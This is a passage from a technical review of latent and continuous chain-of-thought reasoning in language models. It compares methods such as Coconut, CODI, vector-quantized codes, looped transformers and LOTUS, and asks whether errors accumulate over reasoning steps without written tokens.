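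They also stopped the models early to see when the right answer first became readable. On GSM8K, the share of problems solved kept rising up to the sixth thought. But their measure counts a problem as solved if the answer was right at any step so far, so it can't fall. A problem that a model got right at the third thought and wrong at the fifth would still count as solved.

When Aswal and colleagues removed all the thoughts at once, Coconut's score on GSM8K fell from 35.7 to 7.7 percent, and CODI's fell from 41.8 to 25.6. Coconut's drop probably overstates how much reasoning its thoughts contain, since its final training stage never included answering without them. The 9-point gap between Coconut and the pause-token version is a better estimate of how much feeding back hidden states helps.

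Another of their results shows how much the training schedule matters. A variant of Coconut whose training sometimes returned at random to other stages scored 30.8 percent with its continuous thoughts and 39.1 percent without them. The mixed training had probably preserved its ability to write the steps out, which worked better.

### How much of the deficit is noise?

Very little of Coconut's deficit on GSM8K seems to come from noise that any continuous model would accumulate. In Aswal and colleagues' tests with GPT-2, CODI scored 41.8 percent and written reasoning 41.9. *Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought* reports almost the same scores, 42.1 percent for CODI and 42.3 for written reasoning, but only 22.2 for Coconut. Coconut and CODI both normally take six steps on these problems and feed back the same kind of state, so noise that unavoidably built up over those steps would lower CODI's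 score too.

Results with larger models also point to training. With Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, Wei and colleagues report these scores on the full GSM8K test set:

| Method | Latent states | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 0 | 81.2% |
| CALR | 32 | 63.8% |
| RoT | 32 | 37.8% |
| Answer only | 0 | 26.2% |
| Coconut | 6 | 16.1% |
| CODI | 6 | 7.1% |

Accuracy seems to depend more on how researchers build and train the models than on how many continuous steps the models take. CALR beats RoT by 26 points with the same base model and the same number of states. Coconut and CODI do worse than a model that answers immediately, and much worse than CALR, even though CALR uses more than five times as many states as they do. If the number of steps were the main problem, CALR would probably do worse than both. Looped transformers narrow the gap in some comparisons,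 which also suggests that design and training matter.

This still leaves CALR 17 points behind written reasoning, and noise may explain some of the gap. Wei and colleagues found that their reader could answer 96.7 percent of problems from latent states computed from the correct written solution, but only 62.5 percent from states the model generated itself. So 32 continuous states can hold a solution with little loss, and nearly all the errors arise when the model has to generate those states. But we can't tell whether the model chose a wrong method at the start or began correctly and drifted.

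The two explanations also overlap, because the noise in the error-correction argument includes learned flaws, and poor training produces more of them. In most of the failures with known causes, the model never had the right intermediate result, rather than having it and losing it over later steps.

These results don't refute the claim about long reasoning, because all of the chains are short. Coconut takes six steps. CALR produces its 32 states in four blocks of eight, so the model feeds its own output back only three times. By comparison, Qwen3-4B's written traces on competition problems averaged more than 21,000 tokens.

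Like the noise-injection experiment, these tests were too short to show how errors grow. Suppose each step has a gain of 1 and adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the final answer is wrong if the accumulated noise exceeds 10 in either direction. The answer would be wrong about once in 22,000 attempts after six steps, 4.6 percent of the time after 25 steps, and 32 percent of the time after 100.

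### The missing experiment

A proper test would need a task that gets longer without getting harder at each step. For example, a model could track the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. There are always 120 possible orders, so the model doesn't have to handle growing numbers as it would in matrix multiplication. The same shuffle applied to two different orders always gives two different results, so an early mistake never disappears by itself.

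Researchers would train several versions of one base model, with one step per shuffle. The first would pass on its continuous state unchanged. The second would round the state to the nearest of 120 learned vectors, and the third would write one of 120 ordinary tokens. Comparing the second and third versions would separate the benefit of rounding from any benefit of using words. The model should see one shuffle at a time and have no access to earlier positions, or it could recompute the order from the cache. Later tests could restore that access to measure how much it helps in practice.

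All versions would need training on the correct order after every shuffle, so that their states have to encode that order. Swapping in states from another problem, as Wei and colleagues did, would confirm that the model uses them. The versions should also be equally accurate over a single step from a correct state. Otherwise the version that learned the task better would be more accurate at every length, whether or not noise accumulates.

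The researchers would then run each model for 10, 100 and 1,000 shuffles, sometimes replacing its state with the correct one. If poor training is the problem, the continuous model will make mistakes even on the first step after a replacement. If noise accumulates, it will do well just after a replacement and fail more often the longer it goes without another. The rounded version should fail at a roughly constant rate. With a failure rate of 0.1 percent per step, it would still be right about 90 percent of the time after 100 steps, but only about 37 percent after 1,000. The continuous model could do better than the rounded version if it learned its own attractors with a lower failure rate.

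## Do discrete codes inside a network make long computation more reliable?

A network can round its state without producing text. After each step, it can replace the state with the nearest entry in a learned list of vectors, called a codebook, and continue from that entry. If rounding is what makes long computation reliable, such codes should work about as well as tokens. If they do, that would support the claim that discrete states resist error, but it would weaken the case that capable models will keep reasoning in words.

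### Rounding to the nearest code

The usual method is vector quantization, which replaces a network's state with the nearest entry in a codebook. Suppose the state has only two numbers and the codebook has three entries, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0). If the network produces the state $h$ = (0.8, 0.3), the distances to A, B and C are 0.36, 1.06 and 1.82, so $h$ is replaced with A. A small error that changed the state to (0.7, 0.4) would make no difference, because A would still be nearest. The boundary between A and B is the line where the two numbers are equal, and $h$ is 0.35 away from it. An error larger than that in the direction of B would change the result to B.

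Rounding makes training harder. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) would change if each number changed slightly. But a slight change in $h$ almost never changes the nearest code, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero, and the layers before it learn nothing. The standard solution, the straight-through estimator, copies the gradient past the rounding:

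$$\hat h = h + \mathrm{sg}[c - h]$$

Here $c$ is the nearest code, and sg makes the program treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. $\hat h$ equals $c$, but the gradient reaches $h$ as if there had been no rounding. If increasing the second number in A would lower the loss, training raises the second number in $h$, perhaps from 0.3 to 0.4. The output stays the same until $h$ crosses the boundary and the network switches to B. The copied gradient can therefore be misleading, because B may be worse than A even if a slightly shifted A would have been better.

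Two more terms keep the states and the codes close together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[h] - c \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert h - \mathrm{sg}[c] \rVert^2$$

The middle term moves the code towards the state, and the last one, the commitment loss, moves the state towards the code. With $\beta = 0.25$ and a step size of 0.1, these terms alone would move A to (0.96, 0.06) and $h$ to (0.81, 0.285). They don't move B or C, because neither is the code nearest to $h$. A code that is never nearest to any state never moves, so a network can end up using only a small part of its codebook.

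### Networks that forgot their states

Researchers tried rounding inside networks long before language models, because they had seen continuous states drift. In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993), Zeng, Goodman and Smyth trained recurrent networks with four or five hidden units to recognize regular languages, such as the strings of 0s and 1s that never contain "000". The networks learned to keep their states in separate clusters and worked well on strings about as long as those in training. On longer strings, the clusters in 14 of 15 networks merged until they were indistinguishable. In one network trained on strings of up to 15 symbols, the clusters were already merging in a test with strings of up to 50.

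These networks had no added noise, so the drift came from imprecise weights. This is good evidence that learned continuous states can accumulate error, though it doesn't show that they must. A year later, Manolios and Fanelli found that networks trained for long enough could become true finite automata.

Rounding the states only after training made performance worse. In one example, accuracy on the training strings fell from 100 to 85 percent because the rounding rule did not match where the clusters lay. Zeng and colleagues then rounded during training, so that each hidden unit could pass on only 0.8 or 0.2. They computed the gradient using the slope of the smooth function that the rounding had replaced, much as the straight-through estimator does. These networks were guaranteed to stay stable on strings of any length, because a network with finitely many exact states and no noise is a finite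 automaton. Training took about 30 percent more passes through the data, partly because it continued until the rounded networks classified every training string correctly.

A stable network may still have learned the wrong automaton. Das and Mozer therefore made the rounding gradual in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*. They assumed that each observed state is one of a few true states plus Gaussian noise, and replaced it with an average of the true states, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, suppose the true states are 0 and 1, both equally common, and the network produces 0.3. If the assumed noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the result is 0.31, so the state barely moves. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the result is 0.007, which is almost complete rounding. Their method lowers the assumed noise as the network improves.

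They tested it on seven regular languages, with ten networks per language and 3,000 new strings. It made fewer mistakes than networks without rounding, networks rounded after training, and networks with fixed rounding like that of Zeng and colleagues. So the way a network learns to round also affects its accuracy.

Mozer later returned to the problem without hard rounding. *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mozer, Kazakov and Lindsey, 2018) added a small attractor network to clean up the hidden state after every step, and trained it to restore hidden states corrupted with random noise. The resulting network was better than a plain recurrent network at telling whether a ten-bit sequence had an odd number of 1s. It also beat an identical network without the noise training, so the attractor network's architecture alone didn't explain the improvement. But the test sequences were no longer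 than the training sequences, so the experiment can't show whether the method stops errors from building up over longer runs.

### Splitting a vector into segments

Choosing one of 10,000 codes conveys about 13 bits, even less than choosing a token does. A network can convey more by cutting its vector into segments and rounding each one separately. In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) did this to messages between parts of a network, using the same codebook for every segment. With 15 segments and 30 codes, there are $30^{15}$ possible messages, or about 74 bits, but the network has to learn only 30 codes.

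More segments also mean more chances to round wrongly. If each segment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing on the wrong code at each step, a state with 32 segments has a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error per step. Over 100 steps, that chance rises to about 27 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single segment.

Liu and colleagues rounded the results of attention in the last two layers of a transformer that answers questions about pictures. With eight segments, accuracy on questions about relations between two objects rose from 76 to 88 percent. It was 80.5 percent with one segment and 84 percent with 16, so an intermediate number seems to work best. A 2022 follow-up, *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, lets the network adapt the number of codes and the size of the codebook.

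They also compared rounding at different places in a recurrent network made of several modules. When the task was to add up a sequence of numbers, rounding the updates to the recurrent state worked better than no rounding, but much worse than rounding the messages between modules. This is a problem for any argument that assumes the state passed from step to step is the right thing to round.

A theorem in the paper about robustness to noise limits how far a network's average performance on its training examples can differ from its performance on new ones. This limit is tighter when messages are rounded. The theorem does not cover how an error grows from one step to the next.

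### Arithmetic on larger graphs

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct modern test, in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*. They trained small transformers from scratch on graphs of linked calculations. Some nodes start with a number from 0 to 22, and each of the others adds, subtracts or multiplies the values of earlier nodes and keeps the remainder after division by 23. The training graphs had up to 32 nodes, and the test graphs had up to 128. An answer counted as correct only if every node's value was right.

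Their design combines four elements:

- **Recurrent computation.** The model is a looped transformer. Each loop should work out the nodes that depend only on nodes it has already solved, and deeper graphs get more loops.
- **Supervision of each step.** After loop $t$, training scores the values of all nodes that are solvable within $t$ steps, so the model learns the intermediate results directly.
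- **A discrete bottleneck.** After each loop, the model reads four symbols from the state at every position: the type of symbol, the variable's name, the operation and the value. It takes the most likely option for each, looks up their vectors, adds them together and starts the next loop from the sum.
- **Corrupted states.** During training, the researchers occasionally replace some of the values with wrong ones. The equations remain in the input, so the model can learn to recompute a wrong value from the nodes it depends on.

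The researchers chose this bottleneck's symbols by hand to match the task, instead of using vector quantization with a learned codebook. The bottleneck is closer to writing tokens at every position at once. With 128 nodes, it can carry 128 values, or about 580 bits, from one loop to the next.

They compared versions with different combinations of these elements:

| Version | What it carries forward | Accuracy on graphs with more than 32 nodes |
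|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | Tokens | Good up to about 40 nodes, then falls rapidly |
| Looped, supervised steps | Continuous states | Better than written reasoning, but declines slowly |
| Looped, supervised steps | Rounded states | Much better than continuous states |
| Looped, supervised steps, corrupted states | Rounded states | Nearly perfect up to 128 nodes |

This comparison is much better evidence for rounding than Coconut's weak arithmetic, because the continuous and rounded versions received the same supervision. Altabaa and colleagues plausibly attribute the continuous version's decline to accumulating noise, but larger graphs would lower the score even if noise did not accumulate, because every node has to be right. A model that gets each node right 99.9 percent of the time, independently, would solve about 97 percent of graphs with 32 nodes and 88 percent of those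 with 128. Larger graphs also give the model a longer input to search. Separating these causes would require keeping the number of nodes fixed and changing only the number of dependent steps.

Rounding also let the researchers start each loop from the correct state during training, because the correct symbols are known. The continuous version has no such ready-made state, so part of the difference between the two may come from easier training.

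The evidence about corruption training is less clear. Corruption training gave no significant improvement when the repeated block had two layers, but it made accuracy nearly perfect with four. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that the model needs the extra layers to find and repair old errors before it computes new values. However, the best two-layer model from several random starts solved 99.98 percent of the larger test graphs without corruption training. Corruption training may therefore make success more reliable without being necessary. The comparison also lacks a continuous model trained with corrupted states, so we can't tell whether learning to repair errors would have worked without rounding.

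Written reasoning did worst of the four versions in the table, even though it discretizes after every symbol. Some of these models copied the equations correctly but made arithmetic mistakes, and accuracy depended heavily on how the model represented positions in the text. These were small models without pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about what large language models can do in writing. But it shows that discretization alone is not enough to make a long computation reliable.

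### Codes in place of written steps

In general reasoning, nobody can list the right symbols in advance, so researchers have trained networks to learn codes from written solutions. In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to turn each run of 16 text tokens into one vector and round it to one of 1,024 codes, and a decoder to recover the text from the codes and the question. They then added the codes to a language model's vocabulary and trained the model on solutions with codes in place of the opening. The length of the replaced part varied randomly across examples, up to 256 tokens.

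This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 80.1 to 84.1 percent, and its average across seven sets of mathematics problems from 33.4 to 37.9 percent. Traces were about 10 percent shorter for this model and 17 percent shorter on average across three model sizes.

The codes probably did only a small part of the reasoning. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model's average trace shrank from 209.5 to 193.9 tokens. If the rest of the trace stayed the same length, the model used about one code per problem. When Su and colleagues replaced all of the written reasoning with codes, accuracy fell to 19.9 percent, not far above the 11.8 percent of a model that answered immediately. They suggest that keeping some text helps the model connect the new codes to what it learned in pretraining. *Token Assorted* did not test whether the codes reduce accumulated error, and so few codes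 gave error little chance to accumulate.

In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the whole written trace with discrete codes. Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR) turns a written solution into a picture of the text, compresses the picture into a few vectors, and rounds each vector to one of 10,000 codes. The language model then learns to predict these codes as it predicts words. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers and for codes that a decoder can turn into a useful written solution.

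These are the results with Qwen3-VL-4B on GSM8K, on GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into the same problems, and on average across four sets of word problems:

| Version | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | Average of four | Average reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 81.2% | 53.4% | 79.3% | 108 tokens |
| DLR | 63.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% | 5.4 codes |
| DLR without reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 14.7% | 57.3% | 5.2 codes |
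| The same, with the base model's own image encoder | 44.2% | 12.5% | 54.2% | 31.4 codes |
| RoT | 37.8% | 14.1% | 55.4% | 32 continuous states |
| Answer only | 26.2% | 9.5% | 47.8% | 0 |

DLR's reasoning is much shorter than written reasoning, but also much less accurate. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 54.0 percent with about 30 codes, while written reasoning scored 69.4 percent with about 311 tokens.

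Chang and colleagues say that their codes reduce error accumulation, and that continuous methods suffer from it severely on GSM-Hard. Their experiments do not measure error accumulation. GSM-Hard has larger numbers than GSM8K, but its problems do not require longer chains of reasoning. DLR keeps 29 percent of its GSM8K score on GSM-Hard, while RoT keeps 37 percent and written reasoning keeps 66 percent. If rounding had protected DLR from the problem that harms RoT, one would expect DLR to keep a larger share of its score than RoT.

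Much of DLR's advantage over RoT in the table also seems to come from other parts of the method. Reinforcement learning accounts for 15 points on GSM8K. DLR is probably closest to RoT's set-up when it is trained without reinforcement learning and uses the base model's own image encoder. Both then take about 32 steps, and DLR is 6 points ahead on GSM8K but slightly behind on average. The two systems still differ in their training data and how they draw the text, so this is only a rough comparison of rounded and continuous states.

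CALR, the continuous system with a separate reader, scored 63.8 percent on GSM8K with the same base model, about the same as DLR. DLR-SFT, the version of DLR without reinforcement learning, gives nearly the same answers when it receives another problem's codes, so its accuracy is not evidence that rounding kept a calculation free of errors.

### When the gain is worth the loss

When supervision is the same, rounding seems to make long computations more reliable on tasks with a small set of known states. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states, and arithmetic modulo 23 uses only the numbers from 0 to 22. If the codes match these states, rounding removes errors without losing anything the next step needs. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the comparison by Altabaa and colleagues also changed how the models could train, and its longest plotted runs have only 18 loops.

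For reasoning in general, no comparison yet isolates the effect of rounding over long chains, and the loss of information is harder to avoid. When Chang and colleagues compressed solutions into an average of 3.2 codes instead of 6.3, accuracy on GSM8K without reinforcement learning fell from 48.0 to 42.6 percent. A larger codebook can recover some detail. Accuracy rose as they increased the codebook from 2,500 to 10,000 codes, then levelled off up to 40,000. They attribute the plateau to codes that the model rarely uses, since such codes add little to what a state can convey.

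Learned codes are therefore an alternative to words, but so far a weak one. They can be as discrete as tokens, and a looped model can round many positions to codes at once, whereas a written trace adds one token at a time. However, the model has already learned to use words in pretraining, while it has to learn a new codebook from far less data. Words would keep this advantage even if learned codes removed errors equally well.

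## Can continuous reasoning be kept stable with few tokens or none?

Rounding can stop errors from building up in a network's state, and so can training the network so that its own steps shrink the errors. The error-correction argument depends on such training working less well than writing tokens. Several models from 2026 give reason to doubt that it does, although none of them reasons for thousands of steps without writing anything.

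### A hidden state that travels with the token

With latent feedback, a model writes a token at every step and also passes on the hidden state from which it chose that token. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combined the two into the next input $u_t$ with this formula:

$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the last hidden state, $e_t$ is the vector of the token just written, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned weights. The function $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The token controls how much of each number in the transformed hidden state is kept. If the transformed hidden state is (2, −1) and the token's gate is (0.9, 0.1), the result is (1.8, −0.1). An error of 0.2 in the first number becomes an error of 0.18. The input can therefore carry errors from one step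 to the next, even though the token is exact.

This design is awkward to train because a model that needs its previous hidden state has to process a training text one position at a time. Wang and colleagues avoid this by running the whole text through the model several times. The first pass is ordinary. In each later pass, every position receives the hidden state that the previous pass computed one position earlier. With the text "the cat sat", the second pass gives "sat" a state from "cat". By the third pass, that state includes feedback from "the". Training with $k$ passes therefore covers $k-1$ feedback steps in a row.

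Every extra pass takes about as long as ordinary training on the same text, so Wang and colleagues used them only in the last quarter of training. They first tried a 1-billion-parameter model with 75 percent ordinary batches and 25 percent two-pass batches, on 200 billion tokens. It worked at the number of passes it had trained for, but its predictions and hidden states became unstable when the loop ran longer. They then gave 3 percent of the batches three passes and reduced the two-pass share to 22 percent. With this change, the predictions stayed just as good through 30 passes, and the loop was still stable after 1,000.

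The same schedule failed when they trained on 400 billion tokens. Using four passes instead of three in the final stage restored stability, as did using three passes throughout the last quarter. They chose these schedules by trial and error and do not know why three passes are usually enough.

The table shows the scores of the 400-billion-token model that had more three-pass training, after further training to follow instructions. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, scored by the share of problems solved within three attempts.

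| Model with 1 billion parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 400 billion tokens | 68.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
| Standard, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback off | 68.1% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 40.2% |
| Full-bandwidth, feedback on | 70.7% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 41.4% |
| Feedback on, prompt processed twice | 73.1% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 42.3% |

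Turning on feedback raised the same model's scores by 0.7 to 3.6 points and slowed generation by only about 2 percent. The comparison with the 400-billion-token standard model is less even, because the extra passes meant training took about 1.5 times as much compute. Still, the model did well while feeding back hidden states over answers of several hundred tokens, which suggests that feedback doesn't inevitably ruin long reasoning.

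### How much of the stability comes from the tokens?

The full-bandwidth transformer does not test wordless reasoning, because the sampled token still enters at every step. In the 1,000-pass test the text never changes, so exactly the same token vectors enter on every pass. Wang and colleagues suggest this is one reason the hidden states settle so quickly. A defender of tokens could reasonably argue that the tokens kept the hidden states from drifting.

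However, the version with only one- and two-pass batches diverged even though it also received an exact token at every position, so tokens alone were not enough to stabilize a continuous path running alongside them. Training the model on a slightly longer run of its own feedback stabilized the path.

The stability also seems to come with a short memory. Wang and colleagues took four answers to MATH-500 problems, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the model's KV cache from the text alone. Three passes, which trace the feedback back only two steps, reproduced the cache to within about 1.2 percent and gave the same most likely next token 99.88 percent of the time. Even with the true hidden states, a single parallel pass was off by about 1 percent because of rounding. Feedback from more than a few tokens back made almost no difference. Errors carried by the feedback therefore fade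 quickly, but so does any information that the model has not also stored in the cache or written down.

A later design gives the model access to more of its past computation. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that feedback worked best from the seventh of eight blocks of layers in one model and the eighth of ten in another, rather than from the top layer. They suggest that the final state is too specialized in choosing the next token, which the next step receives anyway. In their Attention Latent Feedback, each part of the network reads the previous position's results from its own depth and every deeper one, and learns how much weight to give each. The model also adds the previous top-layer state to the token's vector.

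This lowered the error on held-out text by 0.022 to 0.024 nats in models with up to 4 billion parameters, which is equivalent to giving the correct next token about 2 percent more probability on average. The largest model's average score on 17 benchmarks rose from 45.1 to 47.0 percent, and the method predicted text better than the full-bandwidth transformer at all three sizes tested. Xiong and colleagues trained it with only two parallel passes. Better predictions do not show that the loop would stay stable for 1,000 steps. Here too, a token enters at every position.

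### Loops that settle down

Looped transformers come closer to wordless reasoning because they write nothing between loops. Early attempts often failed during training, when the hidden states grew without limit. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced this to one part of the loop. They write each loop as

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)$$

where $h_t$ is the state after $t$ loops and $e$ is the model's encoding of the text, which enters afresh in every loop. $A$ and $B$ are learned matrices, and $R$ stands for everything else the layers do. Without $R$, the outcome depends on the spectral radius of $A$, which is the factor by which repeated multiplication by $A$ eventually stretches or shrinks a difference. It plays the same role as the gain $L$ in the simple model of error growth.

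Prairie and colleagues trained looped models at five learning rates, which set the size of each training update. An ordinary looped model diverged at four of the five, and one with extra normalization diverged at three. The diverging runs learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, while the converging runs stayed below 1. *Parcae* builds $A$ so that its spectral radius is always below 1, and trained successfully at all five rates. This condition applies only to the linear part, so $R$ could still amplify errors.

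A loop that shrinks every difference between states can still retain information about the text if it takes the text as input at every step. Suppose the state is a single number that follows $h_{t+1} = 0.5h_t + e$, where $e$ is the input from the text. If $e$ is 1, a start at 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. A start at 10 gives 6, 4, 3 and so on, also approaching 2. If $e$ is 3, both approach 6. The effects of the starting value and any error fade, but the value the loop approaches still depends on the text.

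Trained models often behave this way. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 loops. Three models, Huginn, *Parcae* and a version of Llama converted to loop, reread their input in every loop, and their states quickly settled. The fourth, Ouro, does not reread its input, and its state kept drifting. Blayney and colleagues report that Ouro performs worse when looped beyond its training range, while Huginn performs as well or better.

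These models differ in many other ways, so Blayney and colleagues also varied the spectral radius directly in small models with 140 million parameters. They trained these models with about 8 loops on average and never more than 16, then ran them for up to 128. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With a spectral radius of 0.25, perplexity stayed steady far beyond the training range. With a radius of 1, the hidden states kept growing and perplexity rose. This is good evidence that a continuous loop can stay stable without writing tokens, and that its stability depends on how much each loop shrinks differences.

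A loop that has settled also stops computing anything new. In *Parcae*, the benefit of extra loops levels off, and Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning. Such a loop is well suited to refining one answer. A long calculation is harder because its intermediate results aren't in the original text, so the loop has to preserve each one until a later step needs it.

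*LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) tests looped models on a task where the state must keep changing, so settling on one state would give the wrong answer. The task is to simulate a cellular automaton, a row or grid of cells that all update by the same rule at each step. The paper borrows a method of scaling the layers' contributions from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), whose models loop until their state stops changing and use more loops on harder Sudoku puzzles. With this method and training on sequences of updates, one model stayed accurate to a depth of 60 in every training run and shrank differences faster than any other model in the comparison. A network can keep updating its state accurately while shrinking differences if it learns attractors. But most reasoning lacks the clear discrete states that these attractors can match in cellular automata.

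### More loops than in training

Several recent looped models stop at two loops, according to *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), which presents a method that trains stably with up to 12. The method's average score over seven tasks was highest at 12 loops, though the gains shrank as the number of loops increased. When the researchers held computation roughly constant, fewer loops worked best. Rereading the input did not by itself stop performance from deteriorating at higher loop counts, so the researchers also had to scale the layers' contributions.

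Three other papers ran models slightly beyond their training range. *ARLoop* (2026) trained the extra parameters needed for each loop beyond that range, which should have made the test easier. *dLoop* (2026) adds loops to a diffusion language model, which drafts many tokens at once and then revises them. *UpLoop* (2026) converts an ordinary pretrained model into a looped one.

| Model | Most loops in training | Loops in the test | Result |
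|---|---|---|---|
| *ARLoop* | 4 | 5 to 8 | Perplexity stops improving |
| *dLoop* | 3 extra | 4 and 5 extra | 78.1% and 78.4% on GSM8K, against 78.2% with 3 |
| *UpLoop* | 3 | 4 | Average score rises from 58.07 to 58.55 |
| Small model of Blayney and colleagues, radius 0.25 | 16 | Up to 128 | Perplexity stays steady |
| The same, radius 1 | 16 | Up to 128 | Perplexity rises |

In most of these tests, the extra loops do little harm or good. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to get longer reasoning just by looping more, but it isn't the runaway error we would expect if the case for tokens were right.

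Success can also depend on chance in training. On binary addition, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that some looped models stayed accurate on numbers much longer than those in training, while the accuracy of others with the same design collapsed soon beyond that range. Training methods are also unsettled. *Closing the Loop* (2026) observes that each major looped model has had its own form of instability. It adds that some of the best-known results compare looped models with ordinary models trained on different data, so it is uncertain how much looping itself contributes.

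### Six loops against a written solution

Stability matters little if the model reasons badly. Until recently, latent methods matched written reasoning in GPT-2 but fell behind it in larger models. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) nearly closed this gap at 3 billion parameters with LOTUS, a looped model described in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*.

LOTUS places 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25. It runs the whole model over all of them at once for six loops, each time adding the previous loop's hidden states to the inputs. During training, each position has to predict one token of a written solution after the last loop, and each block covers one step of the solution, in order. At test time, the model writes the answer directly from the positions' hidden states, without converting the positions into tokens.

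| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | Average of three other sets | Thinking time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 71.5% | 62.1% | 339 ms |
| LOTUS | 70.0% | 63.9% | 133 ms |
| CODI | 60.8% | 62.1% | 88 ms |
| Answer only | 38.3% | 50.4% | 0 ms |

Combining LOTUS with CODI's training method raised its GSM8K score to 70.6 percent. When Fan and colleagues used solutions written in full sentences instead of bare calculations, LOTUS scored 68.1 percent, compared with 68.4 percent for written reasoning, and completed its reasoning nearly seven times as fast.

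The loops account for much of the score. The same model scored 22.7 percent with one loop, 55.0 with three and 70.0 with six, then fell to 69.3 with seven. So six continuous passes in a row don't ruin performance. CODI also takes six continuous steps but scores 9 points lower, which again suggests that design and training were the main cause of earlier failures.

But LOTUS uses only six loops, and the problems are short. About 99 percent of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps, which is why Fan and colleagues gave LOTUS six blocks. LOTUS shows that a model can reason without writing tokens, but it relied heavily on written solutions in training. Without them as targets, its score fell to 63.3 percent. After training with them, the model's ordinary token scores ranked the correct solution token first at 71 percent of positions.

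### When small errors grow

Whether an error fades depends on how strongly each step responds to the steps before it. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, turn this into a bound. Let $s_{k,T}$ be the largest factor by which a small change at step $k$ can directly change step $T$. An error at step $i$ can reach step $T$ directly or by way of any step in between, so its total amplification is at most

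$$G_{i,T} = s_{i,T} + \sum_{k=i+1}^{T-1} s_{k,T}\,G_{i,k}$$

If each step depends only on the one before it, this is the product of the sensitivities along the chain, as in the simple model of error growth.

Models with attention can read all earlier steps, so an error can reach a later step by many more paths. Small individual sensitivities therefore don't guarantee stability in a long trace. If every step has a sensitivity of 0.1 to each earlier step, the bound grows by 10 percent per step and reaches about 1,250 after 100 steps. The bound stays below 1 if each step's sensitivities to all earlier steps add up to less than 1.

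Li and colleagues compared the bound with actual errors in three small language models they had trained to run graph algorithms, such as finding shortest paths. Both the errors and the bound grew quickly over one to six steps. The bound was about 8 times as large as the actual error for one model and at least 100,000 times as large for the other two, so it is a better guide to how errors grow than to how large they are. To compute the sensitivities, Li and colleagues replaced each predicted token with an average of all token vectors, weighted by probability, which leaves out any protection from choosing a single token.

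They also proved that training can reduce the amplification, at least in simple cases. In one, a single-layer transformer is given examples of inputs and outputs and has to estimate the weights that link them. At each step, it improves its estimate by gradient descent, moving it in the direction that reduces the error. If one estimate is slightly off, the next step moves it back towards the right answer, so a model that learns this update also learns to correct errors.

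The proof covers linear and quadratic versions of this task. Many other calculations, such as tracking a series of shuffles, do not correct themselves in this way.

Li and colleagues then tried to lower the sensitivities through training. They shortened the written reasoning and used quantization-aware training, which computes each adjustment on a copy of the model with coarsely rounded weights. This favours models that still work when their weights change slightly, and these models also responded less to changes in their inputs. The amplification factor fell to between a third and an eighth of its previous value. Accuracy improved by 3.5 percent on average over seven tasks and by 8.2 percent on longer inputs.

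The method rounds the model's weights, not the states that carry its reasoning. Its success therefore doesn't support discretizing those states, and it suggests that a model can become more resistant to error without rounding them.

### Writing one word in five

A model could also reason mostly in hidden states and write a token when one is needed. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a model, called VITAL. At every step, a small added network called a gate determines whether the model writes a token or feeds its hidden state directly into the next pass.

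To teach the gate, Zhou and colleagues used a separate program that scores how important each word in a written solution is. They kept the top 20 percent of tokens in each reasoning step and replaced every unbroken run of other tokens with a single latent step. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. These are the results with Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K:

| Method | Accuracy | Average steps, written and latent |
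|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 49.4% | 28.3 |
| VITAL with reinforcement learning | 46.0% | 11.4 |
| VITAL without it | 44.2% | 11.5 |
| Coconut | 33.2% | 8.0 |

Written tokens make up a larger share of VITAL's steps than "one word in five" suggests, because each run of omitted words becomes a single latent step. On word problems with solutions in full sentences, written reasoning takes about 82 tokens, while VITAL before reinforcement learning takes about 33 steps. If VITAL writes a fifth of the 82 tokens, about 16 of its 33 steps are tokens. It therefore rarely takes more than one or two latent steps in a row.

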